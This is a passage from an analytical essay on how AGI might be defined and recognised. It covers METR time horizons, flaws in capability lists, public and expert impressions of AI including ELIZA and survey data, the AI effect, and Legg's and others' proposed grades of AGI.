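The chance is 80% when (*t*/*h*)ᵇ equals 1/4, and 99% when it equals 1/99. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Extending the curve that far gives about 20 seconds for Opus 4.6 and three and a half minutes for the early Mythos Preview. The true figures could be quite different, but a 12-hour horizon is clearly a very poor guide to work that has to be right nearly every time. Long jobs need that reliability at each step, because a system that gets each step right 95% of the time will get through twenty steps without a mistake only 36% of the time.

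GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So the uneven profile appears even among similar tasks of similar length, and running the model again often does not help.

Newer models have longer horizons. GPT-6 Astra and others can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, as Faisal reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), but the headline doesn't give the success rate. If 40 hours is the 50% horizon, and the 50% horizon is still four to ten times as long as the 80% horizon, then the 80% horizon is between four and ten hours.

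The horizon on real work may be much shorter than on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolated METR's measure from scores on Epoch's index and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. This was 133 times the figure Naam derived from OpenAI's data on its own research (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one from Google's (about 9 minutes). The comparison is rough, because the 26.7 hours is not a measurement and some of the tasks researchers give agents may be impossible for anyone. But METR says that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic marking, and that agents do worse on messier ones.

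A list that included a success rate, for example by requiring an 80% horizon of eight hours, would help a good deal, but the result would still depend heavily on the choice of tasks and on the people METR timed. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for a version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models were the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with a measured horizon of eight hours could then have a true horizon of three and a half hours or eighteen.

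These choices affect the estimated speed of progress much less, since the doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. METR's data are therefore better for measuring how fast AI is improving than for judging whether a particular model has reached a threshold, which is all a capability list records. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

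### Time, cost and harness

A capability list that only said "finish a Pokémon game" would pass both Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable, while a 100-hour limit would separate them. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which is not far from what a ten-year-old would need, according to Planned Obsolescence.

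Whether AI can do a task also depends on the budget. Cotra suspects that AI agents could already organise a child's birthday party if someone spent more on the harness and computing than anybody would want to. Even comparing the cost of two models is difficult. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, two reviewers disagreed about which model was cheaper because the cost of a task depends on the prompt, the harness and how much thinking the user allows.

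A harness can change the score as well as the price. Huxiu reports a difference of 37 percentage points on the same items with different interfaces. Without a rule about which harness to use, a developer can choose the best one for each test, a critic can choose the worst, and both can truthfully report opposite results for the same model.

### A strong pass without a weak one

If strong AGI is a higher grade than weak AGI, every system that qualifies as strong should also qualify as weak. The Metaculus lists do not guarantee this. Only the weak list includes *Montezuma's Revenge*, so a system that passed all four strong items but could not play the game would qualify as strong but not weak.

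The other weak items are less of a problem. A system that can pass as human for two hours with hostile judges could very probably convince over half of the Loebner judges in 25 minutes, and it would have little trouble with the piano and the door. SAT mathematics is easier than much of MMLU, although MMLU doesn't require a system to read questions from images of the pages. But nothing on the strong list closely resembles exploring the game's 24 rooms. Assembling a model car is also a long task, though a physical one, but the builder has instructions for what to do next and the player has to work it out.

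A forecaster could therefore expect strong AGI before weak AGI without contradiction. The Metaculus medians have always put the weak list first, so most forecasters presumably consider this unlikely, but it is still a problem that the definitions allow it.

Putting the two grades in the right order would be easy. The strong list could include every weak item, or both lists could use the same tests with different pass marks. One of Cotra's pairs of forecasts is almost nested in this way. The easier forecast is for a coherent four-minute video made from a one-paragraph prompt, and the harder one is for a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry. Nearly any system that can make the film can make the video. Cotra later thought the two were too close together, because most of the difficulty might lie in the first four minutes. Nested lists get the order right, but the grades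 can still be almost any distance apart.

### One gap against ten borderline passes

Adding the weak items to the strong list would also make another problem worse, because a system has to pass every item. Suppose a list covers ten abilities and the pass mark for each is 50 out of 100. System X fails if it scores 100 on nine of them and 40 on the tenth, while System Y passes with 50 on all ten.

| System | Nine abilities | Tenth ability | Average | Lowest score | Result |
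|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 each | 40 | 94 | 40 | Fails |
| Y | 50 each | 50 | 50 | 50 | Passes |

Y passes and X fails, although X is twice as good at nine of the ten abilities and only slightly worse at the tenth. This happens because the result of an all-or-nothing list depends only on the lowest score. X could improve from 60 to 100 on the nine abilities without getting closer to passing, and Y's result wouldn't change if it became brilliant at one of them.

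Sometimes the lowest score matters most. A pilot who flies superbly but cannot land should not get a licence. In a job that needed all ten abilities, X would be useless on its own and Y would be mediocre but employable. Most work doesn't need all ten, so an employer can give X the nine kinds of work it does perfectly, give the tenth to a person, and get far more out of X than out of Y. The list is therefore better for judging whether a system can replace a person without any help, but bad for judging how much the system can do. Someone worried about job losses or dangerous misuse needs to know about X long before it passes, because a score of 40 at video games doesn't make a system safe if it scores 100 at chemistry or hacking.

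Y's pass is also fragile. Suppose the tests have random error, so that a system whose true score is 50 is as likely to score below 50 as above it. If the errors on the ten tests are independent, Y has one chance in 1,024 of passing all ten on a given day. X needs a lucky result on only one test. With a typical error of 5 points, it would get the extra 10 points about 2% of the time, so X, which ought to fail, would pass more than twenty times as often as Y, which ought to pass. Repeating the tests a few times would tell the two systems apart, but capability lists rarely specify repeats, and the strong Turing item requires only one demonstration.

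Making the list longer does not help. Each new item is another chance to find a gap, so a very long list mostly measures a system's worst ability. X would pass under a different rule, such as nine passes out of ten or a minimum average. But the tenth ability might be the one that matters, and combining uneven scores is a difficult problem of its own.

### What a better list could fix

Lists have advantages that an informal judgement lacks. The items are fixed in advance, other people can check the result, and nobody can easily reinterpret a failure as a success or the reverse. People often stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it, and a list at least makes them say beforehand what would impress them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that vague goals make claims about AI impossible to refute, because researchers can always find an interpretation that fits afterwards. A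 list avoids this problem because a system can definitely fail it.

In January, for example, Cotra predicted that AI would probably not be able to write, from scratch, a paper that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. In August, after the new proofs, she concluded that the prediction had clearly failed. Several people objected that proving a theorem is not the same as writing a paper, and that AI agents could not explain their work well enough. Cotra reread her wording and called the result ambiguous, though "beaten in spirit". If she had predicted only that AI would not become "really good at maths", both sides could have kept claiming to be right.

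A more careful author could fix many of these problems. The list could state a success rate, a time limit, a budget and a permitted harness, and the strong list could include every item on the weak one. Examiners could require several attempts and have people check the successes for cheating. To deal with leakage, they could keep the tasks private or write new ones for each test. Although METR's experience suggests that this work takes specialists weeks for each model, it is ordinary careful testing.

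If developers know which items are on a list and can train for them, passing those items isn't good evidence about a system's other abilities, however carefully the items are worded. The advantages of a list, that its items are fixed in advance and easy to check, make this problem harder to avoid. Developers know what to aim at, and choosing items that are easy to check favours the things AI learns most easily.

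Examiners could avoid part of the problem by choosing tasks at random from a very large collection and revealing them only on the day of the test. If a system passed 100 such tasks, they could conclude with 95% confidence that it would fail fewer than 3% of the whole collection. This would hold even if the system's abilities were not correlated the way a person's are, because the examiners would be sampling the whole collection instead of inferring performance on most tasks from a few others. But the result would apply only to that collection. A result from software tasks might not extend to other work, since METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Examiners would still have to decide which tasks belong in the collection, and most of the original disagreement about what AGI is concerns that decision.

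A representative collection would also have to include work that software cannot grade. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects of this kind, in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with that of a paid professional and decide whether a client would accept it. The best model matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and on 15.8% by the time the Center for AI Safety published *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. These figures are probably a better guide to general ability than an SAT score, but they depend on the evaluators' taste, and a developer who disagreed about an animation could not prove the evaluators wrong.

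## Computing as magic: what lay impressions can and cannot tell

People might recognize AGI without a list of capabilities. In *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on the history of the term, the writer quotes a friend who said, "We'll know AGI when we see it," and compared it to a court case about obscenity. (In 1964, US Supreme Court Justice Potter Stewart declined to define hard-core pornography but said he knew it when he saw it.) The writer instead expects some company to declare that it has reached AGI, people to argue about it online, and the outside world to look basically the same as the day before.

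Recognising AGI on sight would avoid some of the trouble with lists, because there would be no items for developers to train on. But most people may be in no position to recognise it. The magic objection, as we can call it, goes like this:

1. To someone who does not know how computers work, ordinary software already seems magical.
2. A search engine, a chatbot and a strong AGI therefore all make the same impression on this person.
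3. An impression that is the same for all three cannot put them in order.
4. So it cannot show where weak AGI ends and strong AGI begins.

If the impressions are the same, the rest of the objection follows. Clarke's third law is the natural support for that premise, but it doesn't establish it. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke published the law in *Science* in 1968: "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic." Two things can each be indistinguishable from magic and still be easy to tell apart. Most of the audience at a magic show cannot explain any of the tricks but still find some much more impressive than others. The objection therefore needs evidence that everything seems about equally magical, or at least that the sense of magic depends on something other than what the machine can do.

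### ELIZA

ELIZA, the 1966 chatbot that still fools some people in Turing tests, is the classic case of a program that impressed people far more than its abilities deserved. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote it as a platform for studying conversation between people and machines and did not set out to invent the chatbot.

Weizenbaum (1966) explained exactly how his program ELIZA works. It scans a sentence for keywords, picks the highest-ranked one, and tries to match the sentence to a template for that keyword. One template matches any sentence with "you" followed later by "me". Given "It seems that you hate me", the program puts the text between those two words into a stock phrase and produces "What makes you think I hate you". It would do the same with any other verb. If it finds no keyword, it makes an empty remark or returns to something the user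 typed earlier.

Weizenbaum's best-known script for ELIZA imitates a psychotherapist, because a therapist can get away with seeming to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Users made the same assumption about ELIZA, crediting it with knowledge and insight that Weizenbaum called "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

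Weizenbaum also wrote that programs like ELIZA can "dazzle even the most experienced observer", but that once someone explains one in plain language, "its magic crumbles away". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. Weizenbaum wrote his paper to cause this change of view about ELIZA.

*Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), from the Eliza Archaeology project, quotes a 1976 passage in which Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and "surely knew it to be merely a computer program". After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. Her reaction shows that reminding people that something is only software may not be enough to dispel its magic. It does not quite refute his prediction that explaining how a program works would do so, since she could have known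 that ELIZA was a program without knowing how simple it was.

Weizenbaum's cure, explaining how the program works, is also harder to apply to a language model. A reader of the ELIZA paper could have written ELIZA. "It predicts the next word" accurately describes how developers first train a language model, but few people who hear it will think "I could have written that", and it does not explain how the model can prove a theorem.

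### Who finds AI magical

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, measured the sense of magic directly. Across seven studies, one comparing 27 countries and six with about 4,700 participants in total, they found that people who know less about AI are usually keener to use it. In one study, 1,006 Americans, recruited to match the national population, took a 25-question test of their knowledge of AI. They then rated statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" from 1 to 7. They also used a seven-point scale to show whether they would rather have a person or an AI do each of five tasks, such as creating a recipe or making up a funny story.

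Each extra correct answer on the test was associated with a drop of 0.09 points in how magical AI seemed and 0.10 points in the preference for AI. Someone who scored one standard deviation (between four and five answers) below average would find AI about 0.4 points more magical. Knowledge accounted for about 11% of the variation in the magic scores. That is a respectable figure for a survey, but plenty of people could still know little about AI and see nothing magical in it.

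Tully and colleagues conclude that people who know less about AI are keener on it because it seems magical to them. Based on their figures, this sense of magic seems to have accounted for between a tenth and three tenths of the link between knowledge and keenness in this sample. They measured people's knowledge without trying to change it, so they did not establish Weizenbaum's claim that teaching people about AI would make it seem less magical.

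Another of their studies, with 1,000 people and a 17-question test, is stronger evidence against recognising AGI by its magic. People with lower scores again found AI more magical, but they thought it less capable of tasks such as composing a song, driving a car or piloting a plane. The difference was small, at 0.07 points per answer. Still, if the sense of magic were a good measure of ability, we would expect people who found AI more magical to think it more capable too.

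But these studies also weaken the magic objection, because the sense of magic seems to depend on the task. In the last study, some of the 1,006 participants considered tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial for a news outlet, while others considered matching tasks that don't, such as checking facts for a news outlet. People who knew less about AI were keener than those who knew more to have it write the editorial, but less keen to have it check facts. Tully and colleagues think the likely reason is that AI doesn't seem magical when it does something people already expect of computers. They did not ask about magic in this study, so this is an inference. If it is right, the first step of the objection is too strong, because people who don't understand computers find only some software magical, mainly the kind that seems human.

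Misconceptions about AI can also be mundane. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. Asked what a chatbot does when it answers a question, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a person in the background writes the answer. Only 28% chose the option that it guesses the next words from learned patterns, and regular users did no better. The database answer is somewhat understandable, since many chatbots can search the web before they reply. But someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database will have trouble telling it from a search engine. The second step of the objection may therefore be partly right, but because of this ordinary misconception rather than because computing seems like magic.

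### What the public thinks AGI is

Surveys about AGI get very different answers depending on what they ask. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) surveyed American adults in 2021 and 2023. According to BroBible, relaying a report in *New Scientist*, 30% of respondents thought there was already AGI that could do any task a human can. In the survey that *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites, only about 20% thought that "human-level AI" already existed, although the two descriptions sound almost the same. The blog post *My hobby* reports an informal poll that described superhuman AI and asked whether it would ever be possible. Only 25% said yes in mid-2025, and 35% did about six months later.

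Taken at face value, more people thought AGI had already arrived than later thought it could ever arrive. But the polls asked about different things, and the blog post doesn't name its polling company, so the figures don't establish a trend. More likely, most people have no settled view of what AGI is and judge whatever description the pollster gives them. *My hobby* describes asking some people on the street what AGI stands for and concludes that the share who knew would round down to zero. YouGov (2026) found that even "LLM", for large language model, was familiar to only 34% of Americans in April 2026, and to 41% of those who used AI daily.

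People who do have an idea of AGI may have got it from films. In Emory University's *Q&A* (2025), Joe Sutherland, director of the university's Center for AI Learning, says that people who talked about AGI used to mean film machines with wills of their own, such as HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* or Skynet in *The Terminator*. Some laboratories now use the term AGI for a program that matches experts at specific tasks. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that when many people say "AGI" they mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine has a soul or is conscious. Fiction seems to shape ideas of "AI" less than ideas of "AGI". In *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues asked 5,119 adults which technology first came to mind, and about three in ten mentioned chatbots, while only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction.

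Few people are confident that today's chatbots are conscious. At the end of 2024, 17% of a representative American sample believed that sentient AI existed, 45% did not, and 38% were unsure, according to *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026). In a second sample, from the recruitment site Prolific, 11% believed it. The Prolific participants had much more experience with AI (64% had had a conversation with one, compared with 29% of the first sample), but they also differed in education and politics.

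Two thirds of participants in a study by Colombatto and Fleming thought ChatGPT might have some potential for conscious experience, but *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) points out that the median rating was only 16 on a scale from 0 to 100. It also reports that when an AI claimed to be sentient in another experiment, the average rating rose only from 9.5 to 15.1, and participants tended to think the AI was pretending. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) says that such beliefs already go beyond the evidence and are likely to become more common as developers make chatbots more humanlike.

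People who know little about how AI works can still rank abilities sensibly. In July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 Americans whether AI is currently better or worse at thinking than various kinds of people. The table shows the share who said "better" minus the share who said "worse".

| Compared with | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The average toddler | 45 |
| The average elementary school student | 40 |
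| The average high school student | 27 |
| The average person | 4 |
| The average computer programmer | 2 |
| The average college professor | 1 |
| Democrats | 13 |
| Republicans | 15 |

The first six rows are in a reasonable order, which is hard to explain if most people see AI as just magic. The last two, Democrats and Republicans, do not fit. Together they make up a large part of the population, so AI can hardly be far ahead of both and about level with the average person. Many respondents were presumably giving their opinion of the other party. Respondents also distinguished between kinds of thinking, favouring AI by 44% to 18% on factual questions and people by 37% to 25% on questions that need creativity.

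So lay people can rank, at least roughly, but the poll doesn't show that they agree on when AI reaches human level. About a third thought AI was better than the average person, slightly fewer thought it was worse, and a quarter thought the two were about the same. Anyone waiting for the public to recognise human-level AI would have to decide which of these groups to believe.

### The AI effect

The opposite mistake is to stop calling something intelligent because a machine can do it and we understand how. This is known as the AI effect, and Weizenbaum's two shelves are an early description of it. *Ways to think about AGI* retells an old joke that "AI" only refers to things computers can't do yet, since people call everything else software. The essay suggests that people may also call a future model's general intelligence software, and then have to invent another term to replace "AGI". According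 to Musser, the field itself used to redraw the boundary between machine and human after every advance, including the programs that beat people at chess and Go.

Sometimes people are right to change their minds like this. Before Deep Blue, it was reasonable to think that beating the world chess champion might take something close to general intelligence. Deep Blue won without it, so chess became poor evidence of general intelligence. But it is a mistake to dismiss an ability only because someone has explained it. A program does not play worse chess after we read its source code, and a complete account of how the brain works would not show that people lack intelligence.

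The magic error lowers the lay threshold for AGI, and the AI effect raises it. Suppose someone's impression of a system is the sum of its ability and its mystery, and they call it AGI if the total reaches 100. To a newcomer, a chatbot might have 60 points of mystery, so it needs only 40 points of ability. After two years of daily use, the mystery falls to 15, and a system needs 85 points of ability. The same person who would have called a model with 45 points of ability AGI at the start would now reject a much better one with 75. The numbers are invented, but they show how AGI could seem to arrive and then disappear while the technology only improved. A newcomer and an experienced user could also reach opposite verdicts on the same system on the same day.

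The surveys suggest that familiarity makes AI less mysterious to people without lowering their estimate of what it can do. In the YouGov poll, people who used AI a lot were more likely than others to say it was better than humans at factual questions, complex reasoning and creativity. Perhaps they use it because they already think highly of it. But in the study by Tully and colleagues, people who knew more about AI also rated it as more capable, while finding it less magical. So the AI effect probably has more to do with what people are willing to call "intelligent" than with underrating the machine. Someone can think that a program is better than they are at most of their job and still say that it isn't really intelligent, so asking how well it does the job is more useful than asking whether it is intelligent.

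### Ng's worry about definitions

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, argues in *The Easiest Way to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence* that replacing unsteady impressions with a precise technical definition can make public understanding worse. For example, suppose researchers define a robot as self-aware if it can recognise itself in a mirror. This is a natural test, and it is not very hard to build a robot that passes it. Some years ago a robot did pass, and news reports announced "conclusively" that robots were intelligent and self-aware. Readers did not know about the narrow definition, so they took "self-aware" in its ordinary sense.

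Ng fears the same for AGI, and says the easiest way to achieve it might be to redefine the term. He thinks most people take AGI to mean AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. A company could choose an easier definition, meet it, and claim to have achieved AGI with a system that falls short of what most people mean by the term.

There is some evidence that people would take even a plain claim about an AI's ability as a claim about consciousness. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers which jobs an AI could do at human level without subjective experience, that is, without feeling and perceiving things from its own point of view. Most of the public respondents thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. There was no task for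 which most of the researchers thought so. If a laboratory announced only that its model had reached human level as a therapist, many people could therefore conclude that it had feelings.

The surveys show a public that is mostly unsure, not the rather credulous one that Ng's argument assumes. People were sceptical when an AI told them that it was sentient, though they might well trust a company or a newspaper more than a chatbot. Avoiding definitions would not help much in any case, because headlines about AGI will appear with or without an agreed definition, and without one nobody can say that they are wrong. A better precaution is to state the result together with the word. If a robot is called "self-aware", for example, readers should also be told that it recognised itself in a mirror, so that they can see how little the word was supposed to mean.

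### When lay judgement is good evidence

Lay judgements are much more useful when collected under controlled conditions. Interrogators in a Turing test do not need a theory of intelligence, only an opinion about which witness is the person. When interrogators mistook GPT-4.5 for the human, their errors were what the experiment was measuring. ELIZA's early users had no human to compare it with. When interrogators can make that comparison, they usually identify ELIZA as the machine, so the test is much more informative than asking people how impressed they are.

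Lay people are also the right judges of many results. A parent can tell whether a child's birthday party went well without knowing anything about neural networks, and may be a better judge of it than a computer scientist. If the parent did not know whether a person or an AI had organised the party, neither their knowledge of computing nor their impression of it as magic would affect their judgment. Such tests can show how well a system does a task, but not how many tasks it must do to count as strong AGI, which people have to decide.

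The argument for letting the public make this decision too is that words mean what people use them to mean. This is a good argument about "intelligent" and "understand", which ordinary speakers used long before there were computers, and a company that gives them special meanings in public statements is responsible for the confusion. But ordinary usage can only settle what a word applies to, not what the thing is like. English speakers once called whales fish, which left open whether whales breathe air. There is also hardly any ordinary usage of "AGI" to defer to, because it is a specialists' term and most people don't know what the letters stand for. The public does expect, partly because of films, that AGI would be conscious or superhuman, so anyone who uses the term for something less is likely to be misunderstood.

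### Experts

Experts know more about how the systems work, but they can make either error too. Weizenbaum thought even the most experienced observers could be dazzled, and in 2022 a Google engineer said a language model had developed subjective experience. In a May 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the median AI researcher put the chance that AI already had subjective experience at 1%, compared with 5% for the public. The averages were higher and proportionally closer, at 12% and 16%, because a minority in each group gave far higher figures. The two groups' forecasts of when AI would have subjective experience did not differ significantly.

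Experts can be prone to the AI effect because they know how the systems work. Sutherland argued in 2025 that language models do not reason and "just predict what word comes next". This describes how a model produces an answer, which is not evidence about whether the answer is good. Sutherland also gave a much better reason, that models often failed at logic puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi unless they had memorised the answers. Researchers can test that claim because it is about ability, and it could turn out to be false of later models.

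Not all experts have a considered view of AGI either. *My hobby* reports a late-2024 poll of 38 people at NeurIPS, the largest conference of AI researchers, in which only 63% knew what AGI stands for. The sample is small, and a person can do excellent research on image recognition without needing the term, but it would be odd to treat a vote of the conference as an authority on whether AGI had arrived. *Ways to think about AGI* goes further and argues that experts judge how close AGI is by intuition, because nobody has a good theory of general intelligence.

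The three experts Musser interviewed in September 2026 had long thought about AGI, and they disagreed about whether it had arrived. Agüera y Arcas stands by the 2023 claim that language models were already AGI. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, replies that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn better. Goertzel had been using GPT-6 Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Bach's standard is strict, but researchers can measure how much a system has read and how quickly it learns. They cannot test for Goertzel's spark until someone says what would count as one.

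## Comparison with people: which people, which tasks, how much training

Most definitions of AGI compare the machine with people, which avoids arguments about whether it has some inner spark or soul. But the term "human level" leaves open which people the machine must match, which tasks count, and how much training each side may have first.

How well a program must play chess to match humans depends on which people it is compared with and how much training they get, and it doesn't need to play at all if chess isn't one of the tasks. Most people in the world don't know the rules, so a program that cannot play matches the median human. If the median human gets a month of lessons, the program has to play like a weak club player. If the comparison is with the best human, it has to beat the world champion, as Deep Blue did.

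The amount of training allowed is the detail that definitions of AGI most often omit. Togelius (2025), in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, asks whether an AI system must have its abilities "out of the box" or may have some training and prompting, and how long and expensive the preparation may be. People need preparation too. A newly qualified accountant has had nearly twenty years of education and still spends the first few weeks of a job learning how the office works. A language model has been trained on far more text than the accountant has read, but it has usually had no comparable period to learn how a particular office works.

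### The search for a minimum test

In 2022, when some people were already calling Google's language model PaLM a general intelligence, participants in an online discussion considered the least a machine would have to do to qualify as one. One participant suggested that it should be able to replace people in more than half of all jobs, because an average person can do an average number of jobs after a finite period of training, and an AGI should be able to do the same.

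The objection was that nobody alive can do half of all jobs, so the test would require a superhuman machine. One participant disagreed. He was confident that he could do more than half of them with about three weeks of training for each and no language barrier, because jobs such as running a till or assembly-line work are quick to learn. Someone else replied that this depends on whether we count workers or job titles. The claim may be true of the jobs that half of all workers hold, since millions of people are cashiers, but it is probably false of half the titles in an official classification, where "cashier" and "neurosurgeon" count once each.

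The same test could be one that an ordinary person passes or one that no person has ever passed, depending on the counting rule and the number of weeks of training. The discussion produced many candidate definitions but no agreed minimum.

The popular definition of AGI as a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can sets a standard that no human meets. One defence was that the definition describes humanity as a whole, and that we can sensibly ask when computers collectively will be able to do everything people collectively can. But that question is about all of technology, and a chess program, a calculator and a translation service could each add to what computers can collectively do without any of them being general.

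### A definition that most people would pass

A proposal of 2025 starts from the people such definitions leave out. Its argument goes like this:

1. People are the standard examples of general intelligence.
2. A definition of general intelligence should therefore include at least the average person, and arguably most people.
3. Many definitions of AGI require a machine to do anything that any human can do.
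4. Human abilities vary enormously. Einstein could do things that nearly everyone else could not, and nobody is world-class at everything.
5. So these definitions exclude most people, and probably everyone.
6. We should therefore reject them and set the bar for AGI within reach of ordinary people.

The third and fourth steps are hard to dispute, and the fifth follows from them, but the second is open to challenge. Someone could agree that people are generally intelligent and still want "AGI" to name a point in the history of technology, such as the point at which machines can take over research. That definition would not describe general intelligence, so the fact that most people fall short of it would not count against it. The argument does work against anyone who sets a genius-level bar and presents it as ordinary human level. According to the proposal, people constantly describe AGI as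 a human-level milestone and then dismiss it as distant because current models cannot do things that almost no human can do either.

The proposal then divides AGI into three grades:

- **Baby AGI** solves novel problems at a level well within the human range, even if below average. The author considered that such systems clearly existed by 2025, and that the first was either GPT-4 or one of the early models trained to reason step by step.
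- **Weak AGI** reasons at human level but may lack long-term memory, perception or the ability to go on learning. In 2025 the author thought it was almost here.
- **Strong AGI** can do everything the average person can do on a computer.

Unlike the two Metaculus lists, these grades have a guaranteed order, because a system that can do everything the average person does on a computer must also reason about as well as that person. In this scheme, systems on a par with the best humans count as "weak ASI" rather than AGI, although most other writers would reserve "superintelligence" for something well beyond the best humans.

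One critic replied that a definition that most humans meet is a bad one, because everything interesting humanity does depends on abilities most people lack. An average person does not discover drugs or design weapons, so a machine at that level has little to do with the dangers that made people talk about AGI. The author answered that the best-known warnings are about superintelligence. Nick Bostrom titled his book *Superintelligence*, and the scenario *AI 2027* attributes human extinction to a superintelligent system.

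The reply is fair about extinction, but it could have gone further, because a machine with average abilities is not much like an average person. A company can run a million copies of it at once, around the clock. Even if none of them ever had an original idea, they could greatly change the market for office work. Neither the critic's definition nor the author's would help us anticipate a system with a single dangerous skill.

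The same critic argued that "AGI" already has a meaning, because for about fifteen years before language models, people read that AGI might kill everyone. The critic said they will naturally take the term to mean what they read about, which current AI is not. The author was not persuaded that a muddled term should be kept just to avoid changing its meaning, especially when speakers can easily say which meaning they intend.

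The older meaning of AGI was never uniform enough to support the critic's objection, though the critic is right about what many readers expect. Gubrud's 1997 definition required the ability of a trained worker, not a genius, and Shane Legg of DeepMind says it has a similar flavour to the definition he uses today.

The author amended the proposal after a further comment. The commenter pointed out that most people cannot play chess, but we would still expect an AGI to play a reasonable game, and suggested comparing the machine with the median human after one month of training at each task. The author agreed that training should count, since no new machine could know an organisation's confidential procedures, but preferred "appropriate training" to a fixed month.

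This small change makes strong AGI much harder to reach. The average person could process insurance claims after a month of training. Reading X-rays is also done on a computer, but the appropriate training takes about ten years, after which a fair number of ordinary people could probably do the job. If "appropriate" means as long as the job normally requires, strong AGI has to match radiologists, tax lawyers and engineers, which brings it much closer to the definitions the proposal set out to replace.

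### Legg's minimal and full AGI

In Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg also sets the bar for minimal AGI within ordinary people's reach, at "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". A machine that met only a lower bar would fail at things we expect of people, and many people would fail to meet a much higher one, although we think of people as having general intelligence.

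Legg would test whether a system has reached this level in two phases. Examiners first give it a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, on which they know how people typically perform. If it fails any of them, it is not general enough. If it passes them all, a team of people gets a month or more to search for anything cognitive that people can typically do and the system cannot. The team may look inside the system as well as question it. If they find nothing, Legg would say that minimal AGI is here for most practical purposes.

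The second phase addresses the main weakness of capability lists, because developers cannot train for a task nobody has thought of yet, and the searchers will start with the tasks the list left out.

Legg wanted to avoid a test that most people would fail, but a typical person would probably fail the first phase. Suppose the set has 1,000 tasks and 99% of people can do each one. If failures were independent, only about one person in 23,000 could do them all. Real failures cluster in the same people, so more would pass, but most people have some odd gap, such as being unable to read a map or follow a knitting pattern. A team with a month to study one person would find it.

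One repair would be to let the machine fail as many tasks as a typical person does. Legg might object that the kind of failure matters too, since he describes minimal AGI as the point where an AI no longer fails in ways that would surprise us in a person. Plenty of people can't draw, and nobody is surprised. In December 2025, Legg's examples of AI failures were counting the lines that meet at one point of a diagram and judging which of two cars is bigger when one is further away. We would be very surprised by an adult who could discuss differential equations but not count the lines. A better rule might therefore be to allow a machine only the gaps that are common in people. The examiners would then have to record how often people fail each task as well as how they typically perform.

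Legg calls the next grade full AGI, which covers everything human cognition can achieve, including new theories in physics, symphonies and great literature. He treats it as a separate grade because building a machine that can do what people typically do does not prove that we know every "recipe" needed for the extraordinary feats. If a machine matches the whole range, engineers have nothing left to discover in human intelligence, at least as far as results go.

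Legg expects the two grades to arrive years apart. In December 2025 he guessed that minimal AGI was about two years away and expected full AGI three to six years after that, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. In September 2026 he still gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), which cited an interview with the *Financial Times*. Digg reported that on 25 November he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

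### Hassabis and the test of 1911

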